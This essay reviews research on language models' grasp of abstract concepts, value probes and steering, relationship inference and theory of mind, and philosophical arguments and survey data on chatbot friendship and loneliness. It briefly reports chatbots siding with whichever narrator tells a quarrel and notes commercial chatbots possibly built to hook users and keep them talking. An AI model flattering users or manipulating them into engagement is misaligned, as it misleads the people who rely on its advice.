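Training to follow instructions predicted a human-like map better than any other difference between the models. It added about 0.13 to R² with the other factors held constant. Models trained on images as well as text scored slightly lower than text-only models once the researchers allowed for other differences, though they tested few such models. When they repeated the study with 213 emotion words, including "love", "dread" and "alienation", instruction training again predicted a closer match.

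This counts against the view that models mainly need pictures to get closer to human concepts, but it doesn't show that instruction training improves the concepts themselves. The maps came from the models' answers, and a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may answer poorly even if its internal representations are good. The larger Gemma 3 model scored 0.14 before instruction training and 0.46 after it. It seems more likely that the training taught the model to use information it already had than that it added so much about lions and banjos. Studdiford and colleagues also point out that their evidence is correlational.

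A human-like map doesn't take much understanding either. The researchers also tested fastText, a small and much older system that gives each word a single fixed embedding and can't hold a conversation, and its map was notably close to the human one. Several of the open models also had more human-like maps than GPT-5.4, despite much lower scores on general tests. Grouping related words may be part of understanding them, but a system can do it with almost no other understanding.

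### From an abstract value to a particular case

To judge Lena, a model would have to connect an abstract concept with a particular case. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looked for that connection inside six small open models. The study used ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity, cooperation and patriotism, but not loyalty.

For each value, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that uses a model's activations to estimate how relevant the text is to the value. If x is the list of activations for a word, the probe computes w·x + b and replaces any negative result with 0. The training text consisted of abstract passages, such as explanations of what patriotism means, and unrelated passages. GPT-4o rated the relevance of every word from 0 to 6, and training adjusted the weights w and the constant b to predict those ratings.

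The researchers then applied the probes to stories and to explanations of decisions. In one story about curiosity, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but the word "curiosity" doesn't appear. In all six models, the probe for each value gave higher scores to stories about that value than to stories about the other values. So the models' representations of a general statement about courage overlap with their representations of a story about somebody being brave.

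The probe's weight vector, w, can also be used for steering. Adding a multiple of w to the activations made the models more likely to judge that a borderline event was related to the value, and more likely to choose the option that expressed it. Subtracting w had the opposite effect. Steering didn't change their judgements of the abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may work as "stable anchors" that resist interference.

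There is a more mundane explanation, which the researchers partly acknowledge. The models were already almost certain about the abstract passages, whereas the researchers had removed the clear-cut cases from the stories and decisions. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of a "yes", ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 then rises to 0.73, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.996. Steering would therefore appear to have a large effect on the borderline stories and almost none on the abstract passages, even if abstract values were no more stable than anything else.

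The comparison also lacks human judgements, because GPT-4o rated the training text. The probes' scores for the stories agreed well with ratings from three newer models, but this mainly shows that language models agree with one another. In the listing experiments, models also agreed with one another but differed from people.

The man who slaps crying babies so that he can read would be a harder test for a courage probe, since he fits a neutral description of courage but isn't brave. If the probe responded to him as strongly as to a firefighter, it would be tracking the description. A weaker response would be some evidence that the model had also picked up the evaluative side of the concept. Stories chosen because they clearly illustrate a value can't distinguish these possibilities.

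### What the word "understands" predicts

When we say that Tom understands betrayal, we are partly predicting that he will recognise new cases, explain what was wrong, notice when somebody misuses the word, and see why the victim is hurt. He may be better at some of these than at others, but if he does one well, we expect him to do the rest. That is why a short conversation is usually enough to tell whether someone understands a concept.

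With language models, these inferences are much less safe. GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme but fail to follow it, and fastText could place words roughly as people do, though it could not discuss them. It is also unsafe to infer from a model's failure on one task that it lacks the concept. The ratings and internal features show that models capture more about feelings than the listing results alone suggest.

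Whether models understand abstract concepts depends partly on what we mean by understanding. If it is a single ability behind all these performances, the uneven results are evidence against understanding, at least in the models that produced them. If it has parts and comes in degrees, models have a good deal of it. They represent the emotional and social sides of many concepts, and these representations affect what they write and, at least in small models, carry over from general statements to stories. It is therefore inaccurate to say that such models only manipulate words, but it isn't right to say that they understand as we do either, because we don't know which of their abilities go together.

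In practice, it is better to name the specific ability being tested. An excellent definition of betrayal from her chatbot would tell Maya little about whether it can judge Lena. She would learn more by describing the friend who hides a birthday party and the friend who hides an affair, and seeing whether it treats them differently. But those stories would spell out everyone's motives, and Lena's messages don't, so the chatbot would have to work out from her behaviour what kind of friend she is.

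## Experiments on recognising a relationship from behaviour

People can tell friends from strangers in silent video or from a short recording of their voices, according to studies reviewed in *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Friends, for instance, reply to each other faster than strangers do, and one often laughs during or just after the other's laugh. These judgements are far from perfect, though. A 1992 review found that impressions formed in under five minutes correlated with the facts at only about 0.39.

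### Twenty seconds of conversation

To test whether models can do this too, Girard and colleagues used recordings of pairs playing an ice-breaker game, in which one person asks the other a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Of the 96 pairs, 48 already knew each other and 48 had just met. Every pair discussed the same kind of question, so the topic didn't show whether they knew each other. The researchers cut one clip of about 20 seconds from each recording and presented it as a transcript, as audio, or as video with sound. Just over 90 people judged the clips in each format, and each person judged about a third of the pairs.

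The 26 models came from seven companies, and some are counted more than once. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, took part in all three formats, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 50%. The majority verdict on a clip is the answer most of its human judges gave.

| | Average person | Majority of people | Best model |
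|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.9 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Audio | 56.3 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Video with sound | 60.9 | 71.9 | 66.7 |

None of the gaps between the majority and the best model is statistically reliable. This doesn't show that they are equally good, because 96 pairs is a small sample. The best audio model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 57% to 75%. Its measured accuracy is also inflated because it was chosen as the best of 12 audio models after they were all tested on these same clips.

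Most models scored near chance. Only three, all from Google, did reliably better than guessing, and none of them was working from text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored highest on text, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which suggests that the text ranking is mostly noise.

The weak text results don't count much against Maya's chatbot, even though it works from text. Girard and colleagues chose the game because the words would reveal little, whereas Maya's account of a funeral and twenty years of friendship reveals a lot. They cite another study in which GPT-4o inferred the relationships between film characters from dialogue well above chance. FriendBench is more informative about tone and timing, which a transcript mostly loses. People also judged more accurately when they could see the pair as well as hear them, while the best model's score stayed the same.

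The task tests acquaintance rather than friendship. "Familiar" pairs could be friends, relatives, partners or colleagues, including colleagues who dislike each other. An advantage of this is that every clip has a right answer, because the two people had either met before or not. But a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can recognise a friend.

### Sensitivity and response bias

The best audio model, a version of Gemini Pro, recognised 45 of the 48 pairs of strangers (93.8%) but only 19 of the 48 familiar pairs (39.6%). It answered "strangers" for 74 of the 96 clips. The majority human answer was correct for 62.5% of the strangers and 64.6% of the familiar pairs.

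Scores like these depend on both *sensitivity*, which is how well someone can tell the cases apart, and *response bias*, which is a tendency to give one answer more often whatever the evidence. A judge who always answers "strangers" has an extreme response bias and no sensitivity, yet gets half the clips right. Voxtral, a small audio model, had the opposite bias and labelled every pair familiar.

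Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose each clip gives a listener some amount of evidence that the pair know each other, and the listener answers "familiar" when it exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of familiar pairs labelled familiar, and F the share of strangers labelled familiar by mistake. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers. Then

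d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures sensitivity, and

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)) measures bias.

For the audio model, H is 19/48 and F is 3/48. Girard and colleagues use a standard correction for small samples, which changes these to 19.5/49 and 3.5/49, or 0.398 and 0.071. The z values are −0.26 and −1.47, so d′ is 1.21 and c is 0.86. A positive c means a bias towards "strangers". For the human majority, d′ is 0.68 and c is −0.03, which is almost no bias.

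Favouring "strangers" seems to have lowered the strongest models' accuracy, although Girard and colleagues write that these models reach their accuracy that way. When half the pairs are strangers, favouring either answer lowers accuracy. Under the usual assumptions, an unbiased listener with a d′ of 1.21 would get about 73% of the clips right, compared with the model's 66.7%. In audio, then, the model may have been better than the majority at telling the pairs apart but more biased, although with so few clips the difference in sensitivity could be chance. In video the two had nearly the same sensitivity (1.12 for the model and 1.16 for the majority), and the majority scored higher because it was less biased.

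A bias isn't always a mistake, because someone who mostly meets pairs of strangers should demand more evidence before answering "familiar". Neither the people nor the models were told that the set was evenly split. But if the models had simply learned that strangers are more common, they should all have leaned the same way by similar amounts, and their biases were not that consistent.

The same distinction matters for advice. Klem and Peters found that when the same quarrel was told from both sides, chatbots often judged each narrator blameless. A chatbot that always sides with the narrator would score perfectly on posts by blameless narrators, and its bias would show only when the quarrels were retold from the other side. Before trusting a chatbot that calls Lena's absence a betrayal, Maya would want to know how often it says the same about friends who did nothing wrong.

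Among pairs of the same kind, people and models also tended to get the same clips wrong, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.61 depending on the format. Whether someone judged correctly depended far more on the pair than on the person judging, and people who rated themselves as socially perceptive did no better with audio or video. Some pairs don't behave as their relationship would suggest. FriendBench can't explain why, because it did not isolate the cues that people or models used.

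### What sharing a burrito reveals

*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how people infer two people's relationship from what they do. It builds on inverse planning, the idea that we explain an action by working backwards to what would have made it worth choosing. If Alice walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one, we infer that she wanted Mexican food enough to justify the walk.

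Chen and colleagues add a social cost. If Alice and Bob take bites from the same burrito, most people would guess that they are a couple or close friends, since colleagues would find it awkward. In the model, an action's utility is its reward minus the effort it takes and the discomfort it causes, where

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ.

Risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, for example through saliva or a secret. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest, much like the formality dimension on the map of 159 relationships. The exponent γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. At an intimacy of 0.5, half the discomfort remains if γ is 1 and a quarter if γ is 2.

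An example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. The burrito's reward is 1, the risk of sharing bites is 0.8 and γ is 1. Alice and Bob's level of intimacy is either 0.9 (intimate) or 0.1 (formal), and we think these equally likely before seeing them eat. Sharing bites causes a discomfort of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 if they are intimate and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if they are formal, so its utility is 0.92 or 0.28. Cutting the burrito in half takes an effort of 0.3 and carries no risk, so its utility is 0.7 in both cases. Going without has a utility of 0.

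People don't always pick the best option, so the model makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(5 × utility). If the only alternative is cutting the burrito, an intimate pair shares bites with probability e^4.6 / (e^4.6 + e^3.5), or 0.75, and a formal pair with probability 0.11. We began with even odds, so the probability that a pair who share bites are intimate is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.11), or about 0.87.

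| The only alternative | Chance of sharing bites if intimate | Chance if formal | Probability that a pair who share are intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the burrito | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Go without | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

If there was no knife and they were hungry, even a formal pair would probably have shared, so sharing is weak evidence about their relationship. But if they had barely wanted the burrito, with a reward of 0.3, sharing it would put the probability back at 0.87.

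The same reasoning applies to Lena's absence from the funeral. Anyone judging her needs to know what else she could have done. If she lived ten minutes away and had the afternoon free, staying at home is evidence that she cares less than Maya thought, but if she was in hospital, her absence is almost no evidence of how much she cares.

### How well the theory fits, and what the language model does in it

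In six experiments with 1,554 people in the United States, participants read short stories and rated, for example, how intimate a relationship was, before and after learning what the pair did. In the experiments on inferring relationships, the model's predicted changes in ratings correlated with the average human changes at 0.987, against a ceiling of 0.997 set by how well one half of the participants agreed with the other. A simpler version that treated risky contact as a direct sign of intimacy predicted the direction of the changes, but not that people gave the contact less weight when the pair were hungry or had no easy alternative.

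Other stories replaced sharing food with acts such as sharing a sleeping bag, confiding the details of a breakup or letting someone use an unlocked phone. The fit for these stories was 0.988, and it was still 0.977 when Chen and colleagues reused the weights they had estimated from the food stories. People therefore seem to reason about sharing food and these other acts in a similar way.

For each story, a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, generated a few things the pair could have done instead and scored every option for risk, effort and how well it met their goal. A separate probabilistic model with a fixed structure then inferred the relationship, using formulas like those in the example. Nobody could list in advance every alternative to sharing a burrito, but a language model trained on human writing can generate plausible ones, and the formulas weigh them the same way each time.

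The correlation of 0.99 makes the fit sound more impressive than it is. It is based on averages over many people and 16 stories, which hide most disagreements. The researchers also gave some alternatives more weight after looking at the model's errors. They compared the full system only with simpler versions of its probabilistic part, so the results don't show whether Llama could have made the inferences alone.

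A more basic limit is that the characters are invented, so no fact settles whether they are close. The model predicts what people will infer, whereas FriendBench tests whether their inferences are right. If Iago and Othello ate from one plate, participants and the model would presumably agree that they were close, but neither judgement would show that Iago did not care about Othello's welfare. Chen and colleagues themselves distinguish this kind of caring from intimacy.

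The model also treats the two people as a single planner who knows what the relationship is. Chen and colleagues say this leaves out cases where the two have different expectations, as Maya and Lena may have had.

### Keeping track of what other people believe

Suppose Lena was in hospital on the day of the funeral and asked Tom to tell Maya, but Tom forgot. Lena thinks Maya knows, so she may mistake Maya's coldness for cruelty and keep her own messages short in response. To make sense of those messages, an adviser has to distinguish what Lena believes from what happened. The ability to do this, and to reason about other people's wants and intentions, is called *theory of mind*.

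Psychologists usually test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In one, Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. A child who understands that Maxi has a false belief will say he will look in the blue cupboard. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kosinski (2024) tested GPT-4 on 40 newly written stories of this kind, and it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman (2023) had already found that small changes to the stories could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, answer wrongly. In one of the original stories, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often failed to take this into account.

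Newer models make fewer mistakes on theory of mind tests. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested 2025 models that reason step by step before answering, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models were close to perfect on the classic tests and passed most of a new set of altered stories. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 also avoided a common human error, in which adults who know where an object is overestimate the chance that someone else will look there.

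Almost every model that de Haan and colleagues tried still failed on two of the altered stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. The flower is apparently in plain view, so Adu should see it when he comes back. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that he would look on the chest. The researchers blame difficulty picturing the scene. Claude's wording fits at least as well with a simpler explanation, that it matched the story to a familiar type and overlooked what had changed. Maya's story also resembles thousands of others about neglectful friends, and a model may just as easily overlook the detail that makes it different.

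### Whether correct answers show an understanding of minds

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes an associative theory of mind, which links cues to likely behaviour, from a causal one, which treats beliefs and desires as causes of what people do. Both could pass a familiar test, but only the causal one should carry over reliably to situations that look different.

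In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's reasoning about people's choices carries over from one setting to another. In one set of problems, a character chooses between a box beside him and a basket across the room, given what fruit he likes and what he thinks each contains. In the other, he chooses between a film starting in five minutes and one starting in 90 minutes. The two sets have the same logical structure, so a single theory of how people choose should give matching predictions. GPT-4o's predictions for the two sets correlated at 0.48. When it had to work backwards from the character's actions, its inferences about what he liked correlated at 0.18, and its inferences about what he believed correlated at 0.78.

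Perfect agreement may be too much to expect, since a long wait is arguably worse than a short walk, but that hardly explains a figure as low as 0.18. The burrito system's weights, by contrast, carried over from food to secrets with little loss. However, its consistency comes from the fixed formulas, so the language model didn't have to supply it. The GPT-4o tests date from November 2024, so they are poor evidence about current models.

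Other evidence suggests that models do more than match surface patterns. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Zhu and colleagues (2024) could use the activations of two small models to read a character's belief and the true state of affairs separately. The models therefore represented the two separately, though this doesn't show that they use the distinction well.

Acting on an understanding of what others know is a separate skill from having that understanding, and 2026 models have done worst at it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of characters in a simulated house. Each character can enter only some rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages, so success depends on working out what the others need to hear. The test includes only tasks that models could complete when every character had all the information, so clumsy navigation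 shouldn't explain the failures.

The seven models tested included GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. On the hard half of the tasks, none of them completed any task in all three attempts. When asked directly what another character knew, the models were right 45% of the time on average. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what others know but can't reliably act on it.

Their headline comparison exaggerates the gap, because it counts a task as completed only if the model succeeded in all three attempts, but averages the question scores over single attempts. On single attempts, the gap is still large: GPT-5.4 completed 3.3% of the hard tasks and answered 44.2% of the questions correctly. But the researchers had built these tasks largely by imitating ones that similar models had failed. On the standard half of the tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, and two Gemini models completed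 tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. If the models were generally unable to act on beliefs, they would have done worse on the tasks here too.

Models do better in simpler settings. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect, so a good player had to consider what the employer thought of her. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. So did GPT-4.1, but only when the prompt made it predict the employer's move before choosing its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to cleverer opponents better than people did.

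Those games offer two or three moves and a complete record of what the opponent has done, but Maya's chatbot has neither. It would have to think of the possibility that Lena believes Maya knows about the hospital, which Maya's account never mentions, and then suggest that Maya find out. The false-belief stories don't test this, because they always include someone moving the chocolate.

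## Whether a system that models friendship could be a friend

Knowing how friends behave isn't enough to make someone a friend. A skilled confidence trickster remembers birthdays, asks after a sick mother and notices when his victim sounds low. He may do this better than her real friends because he pays closer attention, but he is not her friend. A chatbot that could read Lena's short messages correctly would have some of the same knowledge, and that knowledge alone wouldn't make it a friend either.

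The trickster lacks goodwill. A chatbot could lack it too, even without wishing anyone harm. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have goodwill, and about whether goodwill is a state of mind or a way of behaving.

### Care that runs both ways

The philosopher Grace Helton starts from a condition that she thinks most philosophers accept. Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, argues roughly as follows:

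1. Two individuals are friends only if each cares about the other for the other's sake, and this makes each of them ready to look after the other for the other's sake.
2. Nobody can look after a thing for its own sake unless it has interests of its own.
3. Language models have no interests of their own.
4. Language models don't care about anyone, because they lack consciousness, passions and a rich set of values.
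5. Therefore a person and a language model can't be friends.

The third premise is compatible with a model doing well or badly in some sense. A swimming pool does well when people can swim in it, and a record collection does well when the records play. Someone who stores her records carefully is looking after them, but for the sake of the people who will listen to them. Helton thinks a chatbot's interests derive in the same way from its users and its function. Maya might become very fond of her chatbot, but she could do nothing for it in return.

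Helton mostly assumes the third premise rather than arguing for it. One reader of her post asked why a desire that might go unsatisfied wouldn't be enough to give a model interests. In her replies, Helton agreed with another reader that we shouldn't credit models with desires if we can explain their behaviour without doing so. She compared models to the human visual system, which learns and makes predictions although nobody thinks it wants anything. She also suspects that desires require experiences such as pleasure and pain. The comparison is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that models lack desires. Nobody has settled whether any model has experiences.

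The third and fourth premises are probably either both true or both false. If a system cared about what happened to Maya, things could go badly for it when they went badly for her, so it would have something of its own at stake. Evidence that a model really cared about people would therefore undermine both premises.

### If a machine could care, could anyone own it?

Suppose engineers did build a system that cared. Klingsheim (2025), in *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, an essay for an Oxford competition, argues that this would create a new obstacle:

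1. Only something capable of genuine, autonomous interest and care can be part of a friendship.
2. Anything with that capacity is a person, or significantly like one.
3. A person whom other people sell and use is a slave.
4. For the foreseeable future, people will make AI systems in order to sell them.
5. So, for the foreseeable future, any AI system capable of friendship will be a slave.
6. A slave and an owner can have a badly compromised friendship at best.
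7. So, for the foreseeable future, people can have only compromised friendships with AI systems, if they can have any.

The claim that current AI systems can't care implies that they aren't friends, but a system that could care shouldn't be for sale. In Klingsheim's example, Anya buys an AI system called Em for companionship. Em is kind to Anya and starts to care about her. Anya likes Em too, but she wants a new car, so she decides to sell Em. Klingsheim thinks the sale looks sinister because Em has the abilities that made her capable of friendship.

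Other philosophers have worried that people and machines are too unequal to be friends. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, reply that very unequal friendships already exist, for example between people with and without severe intellectual disabilities. This doesn't answer Klingsheim's argument, because nobody owns the disabled friend. Their other example, friendship with dogs, is harder for her to answer. People buy and sell dogs that seem to care about them, and few owners think of this as slavery. Klingsheim could reply that a dog's affection isn't autonomous, or that a dog isn't enough like a person. But a machine might one day care about people as a dog does, and by either reasoning owning it would be no worse than owning a dog.

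The dilemma depends as much on law and business as on the nature of machines. If nobody could own a system like Em, the fourth premise would be false and the argument would no longer apply. Klingsheim says that her arguments support her conclusions but do not establish them.

### Goodwill without feeling

Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, think philosophers have put too much weight on feelings. They define a friendship as a relationship in which the parties wish each other well and find most of their dealings rewarding. Feelings, they argue, matter only as a sign of caring intentions and behaviour. In their example, when Charlie loses a relative, the emotional Shelly may be too upset to help, while the calmer Sam comes and helps. They also mention depersonalisation disorder, which can leave people unable to feel love. One person who had recovered recalled knowing only "academically"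 that they loved their family. It would be harsh to conclude that people with this disorder can't be anyone's friend.

These cases show that a friend needn't feel much at a given moment, but not that something which has never felt or minded anything could be a friend. People with depersonalisation disorder still have lives that can go well or badly, and Helton's condition covers values and concerns as well as emotions.

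Weijers and Munn accept that goodwill must be mutual, but they understand goodwill by what it does. Their example is a robot that cares for a child and works towards what is best for the child instead of simply obeying. They say the robot wants good things for the child, even if it feels nothing. This is a functionalist view, which defines a mental state by the part it plays in producing behaviour, whether in a brain or a computer. They answer the objection that the robot's goals came from programmers by arguing that people's goals came from genes and upbringing.

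Their definition still excludes the trickster. Even if he feels sorry for his victim, he cares too little about her welfare to spare her. The same standard might exclude many chatbots. Klingsheim points out that companies have a commercial reason to build systems that "hook" people. But Weijers and Munn suggest that a chatbot such as Replika, an AI companion app, may have benefiting the user as its main goal, or even its only ultimate one. Friendly replies can't confirm that goal, since a system trained to keep Maya talking would also send them.

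In their later paper, Munn and Weijers add that we could be surer of a machine's good intentions than of a person's, because developers could program out any conflicting intentions. That might be true of a hand-written program, but developers of a language model can't write in its goals directly. They train the model and then test whether it behaves as they hoped.

The definition may also be too loose. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, observes that a nurse and a patient can wish each other well and enjoy their conversations without being friends. He thinks we value friends partly for singling us out and giving us a special place in their world. Weijers and Munn allow for degrees of friendship, so they could call the nurse a weak friend, but then most pleasant professional relationships would count as friendships.

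### Friendship as conduct

John Danaher, in a 2019 paper that both Oxford essays discuss, defends robot friendship on the ground that we never see into our human friends' minds. We take people to be friends because they consistently act like friends, so it would be arbitrary to demand more of a robot that acts the same way. (Weijers and Munn report that he also expects machines to develop the feelings eventually, and uses the droids in *Star Wars* to make this plausible.)

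Klingsheim replies that Danaher confuses our evidence for a friendship with what makes it a friendship. In her example, Ala says and does everything a friend would, but only because Pia's social status protects his own. If conduct were all that mattered, Ala would be as good a friend to Pia as someone who cared about her.

Prvulovich adds that the same conduct is weaker evidence of feeling in a machine. He knows from his own case that human beings have feelings, and he knows that language models learn to predict text. He compares this to watching a play, where the audience doubts the actors' tears because it knows they are acting. This seems right for a system trained on many affectionate messages, since it could write one whether or not it felt affection. He is less convincing when he says that such processes seem "the wrong materials" for feeling, because brain cells passing chemicals to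 one another don't sound like promising materials either.

He also criticises Nancy Jecker, who thinks machines can be persons if they take part in relationships in the right way, for example by supporting others. In his view, words like "supportive" already imply something about the agent's attitude. A bed supports the person lying on it without caring about her, and someone who drops his wallet by accident hasn't been generous.

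The "parasociality" in Prvulovich's title is attachment that runs only one way, like a fan's attachment to a celebrity. Inauthenticity is a mismatch between how a relationship seems and what it is, as with Othello and Iago. All these writers exclude the fan, because they all think friendship has to be mutual. They disagree about what has to be mutual, and about what else friendship requires:

| Does friendship require… | Yes | No |
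|---|---|---|
| inner care? | Helton, Klingsheim, Prvulovich | Danaher, for whom consistent conduct is enough; Weijers and Munn, for whom goodwill without feeling is enough |
| mutuality? | All of them | None of them |
| equality? | Klingsheim, at least in that neither friend owns the other | Munn and Weijers |
| freedom to leave? | Klingsheim, by implication | Munn and Weijers, by implication |

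Munn and Weijers count it as an advantage that chatbots are always available and never get sick of us. A Hindustan Times column, *Are we giving up on each other when we befriend AI bots?*, treats this as a shortcoming because a bot, unlike a human friend, cannot be hurt, leave or be owed anything.

The burrito example suggests why freedom to leave might matter. Sharing bites was weak evidence about a hungry pair's relationship when they had no knife, because they had no easy alternative. If Tom drives over at three in the morning because Maya can't sleep, he shows that he cares, since he could have stayed in bed. A chatbot gives up nothing by answering her at that hour, so its answer may help her but is no sign that she matters to it.

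### Whether the imitation is bad in itself

Even if chatbots aren't friends, people may gain or lose by treating them as friends. In her second essay, *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), Helton argues that some of these relationships, which she calls pseudo-friendships, are bad in themselves, whatever their effects. In these relationships, a person tries to use her capacity for friendship on a chatbot but must fail because of what the chatbot is. Helton thinks this capacity is one of the most valuable humans have, so thwarting it is bad.

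She compares this to blocking someone's way on the pavement, which is bad even if the person can walk freely elsewhere. Likewise, people who turn to pseudo-science for knowledge won't get it, even if they enjoy the search. Her claim doesn't apply to people who use a chatbot to relieve boredom or practise conversation, and she accepts that other benefits can outweigh the harm, for example when a chatbot relieves an isolated person's loneliness.

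A reader called Luke objected that someone who ties her own legs together can't walk, but this seems harmless if it is what she wants. Similarly, a lonely man might know that a chatbot can't be his friend and still talk to it as one because it makes him feel better. Helton's account covers him, because she says that people in pseudo-friendships needn't believe the care is mutual, as long as they experience it that way. But it is hard to see what has thwarted him if he gets what he wanted. Her argument works better for people who really hope for a friend. For people who don't, Luke suspected that any harm lies in the effects, such as social skills that weaken from lack of use.

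Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies well-being and published the book *Artificially Yours* in May 2026, also thinks the risk lies mostly in the effects. In Sventek's interview piece *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, she says that ideal friends are close, enjoy each other's company, do things together and each care about the other for the other's sake. In her view, chatbots can't be ideal friends because they can't care about us, at least for now. But many human friendships also fall short of the ideal and are still useful or fun, and a chatbot can be good for us in the same way. Unlike Helton, who finds something bad in the imitation itself, Tiberius thinks only that it lacks something good. She mainly fears that chatbots will replace people, especially for the young, who won't learn how to treat a friend from a companion they can switch off.

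Fröding and Peterson, whose work Weijers and Munn describe, draw on Aristotle to reach a similar view. They think real friendship requires mutual admiration, which a machine can only mimic. At best, people can have an "as-if friendship" with it, which they may enjoy or learn from. But Fröding and Peterson are stricter than Tiberius about users' feelings, and say that users ought not to feel friendship towards the machine.

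### What users call their chatbots

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports on a commissioned survey of more than 4,000 American adults who use the internet. It classes 27% of them as "AI companion users". The Hindustan Times column overstates this finding when it describes the group as having significant social and emotional interactions with AI. To qualify, people only had to have used a chatbot in the past six months for one of seven purposes, including to amuse themselves. Within the group, 66% had used one for entertainment, 38% for advice on personal matters and 20% for company when they felt lonely.

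The researchers then asked 1,000 of these users whether they considered AI a friend. Thirty-one percent said yes, 53% said no and 15% said it was more complicated than that. Since 31% of 27% is about 8%, roughly one adult internet user in twelve considers AI a friend.

The share of companion users who describe AI as a friend depends on how the question is worded. The detailed tables from Rainie and Husser's (2026) survey show that 42% of companion users agreed that their interactions with AI were "a kind of friendship". But only 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when the other options described AI as just a tool or mostly a tool. These groups make up about 11% and 5% of all adult internet users.

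Among companion users, 44% of those with two or fewer close relationships called AI a friend, compared with 23% of those with six or more. A single survey can't show whether isolated people turn to chatbots or chatbots draw people away from one another. Most companion users (59%) would still rather talk to friends or family, while 11% prefer AI.

About 36% of respondents agreed that AI cares about their well-being. One thought it doesn't, but wrote that it is "good at making me feel like it does", which is close to Helton's distinction between believing in mutual care and experiencing it. Another wrote, "AI is my only real buddy that won't betray me." But something can keep a person's secrets without being loyal, as a safe does.

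These answers show that many people now use "friend" for something that most philosophers would not call a friend. They can't settle the philosophical dispute, because people can be wrong about their own relationships, as Othello was.

Users also depend on the company behind the chatbot. Lee Rainie, who directs the Elon centre, told the Hindustan Times columnist that such relationships "are not guaranteed to be permanent", because a company can shut a bot down. Weijers and Munn think a company planning a shutdown might owe its users a warning or compensation.

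### Whether companion chatbots relieve loneliness

Lonely people may be especially likely to seek out a chatbot, so comparing users with non-users is weak evidence of its effects. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the chatbot. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three such trials that measured loneliness, with 95 people using an AI system, which could be a robot, and 95 in control groups. Loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations lower among those who used the systems, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.57 lower to 1.23 higher, so the trials are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or serious harm.

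Two small studies of voice assistants look more encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent use of a smart speaker was associated with less loneliness two months later. But the participants chose how often to use it, so the frequent users may have differed in other ways. In the other, 50 older adults with chronic pain used a voice assistant twice a day for 12 weeks, and loneliness fell significantly among those who followed an enhanced routine. Both groups used an assistant, so the study can't show how they would have done without one.

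A speaker that reminds someone to stretch is also very different from a companion designed for affection. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on both kinds of system, treats even the better studies of companion chatbots as only "emerging" evidence that the chatbots relieve loneliness. It finds harms in some groups of users, such as dependence and chatbot use replacing human contact, but no estimate of how common these harms are in the population.

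*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who spent 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The word games served as a control, since any new daily activity might lift someone's mood. The study links the chatbot's social effects to how far people attributed human qualities to it. This link is a correlation, because the researchers could assign people to use Replika but not to see it as human. Three weeks is also very short compared with most friendships.

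*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period but has no random assignment. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a chatbot service, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to explain the link. The researchers corrected for possible differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed, but with 63% of the sample gone, the findings depend heavily on that correction. The cause could also run the other way, since someone whose friendships are already failing may see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more.

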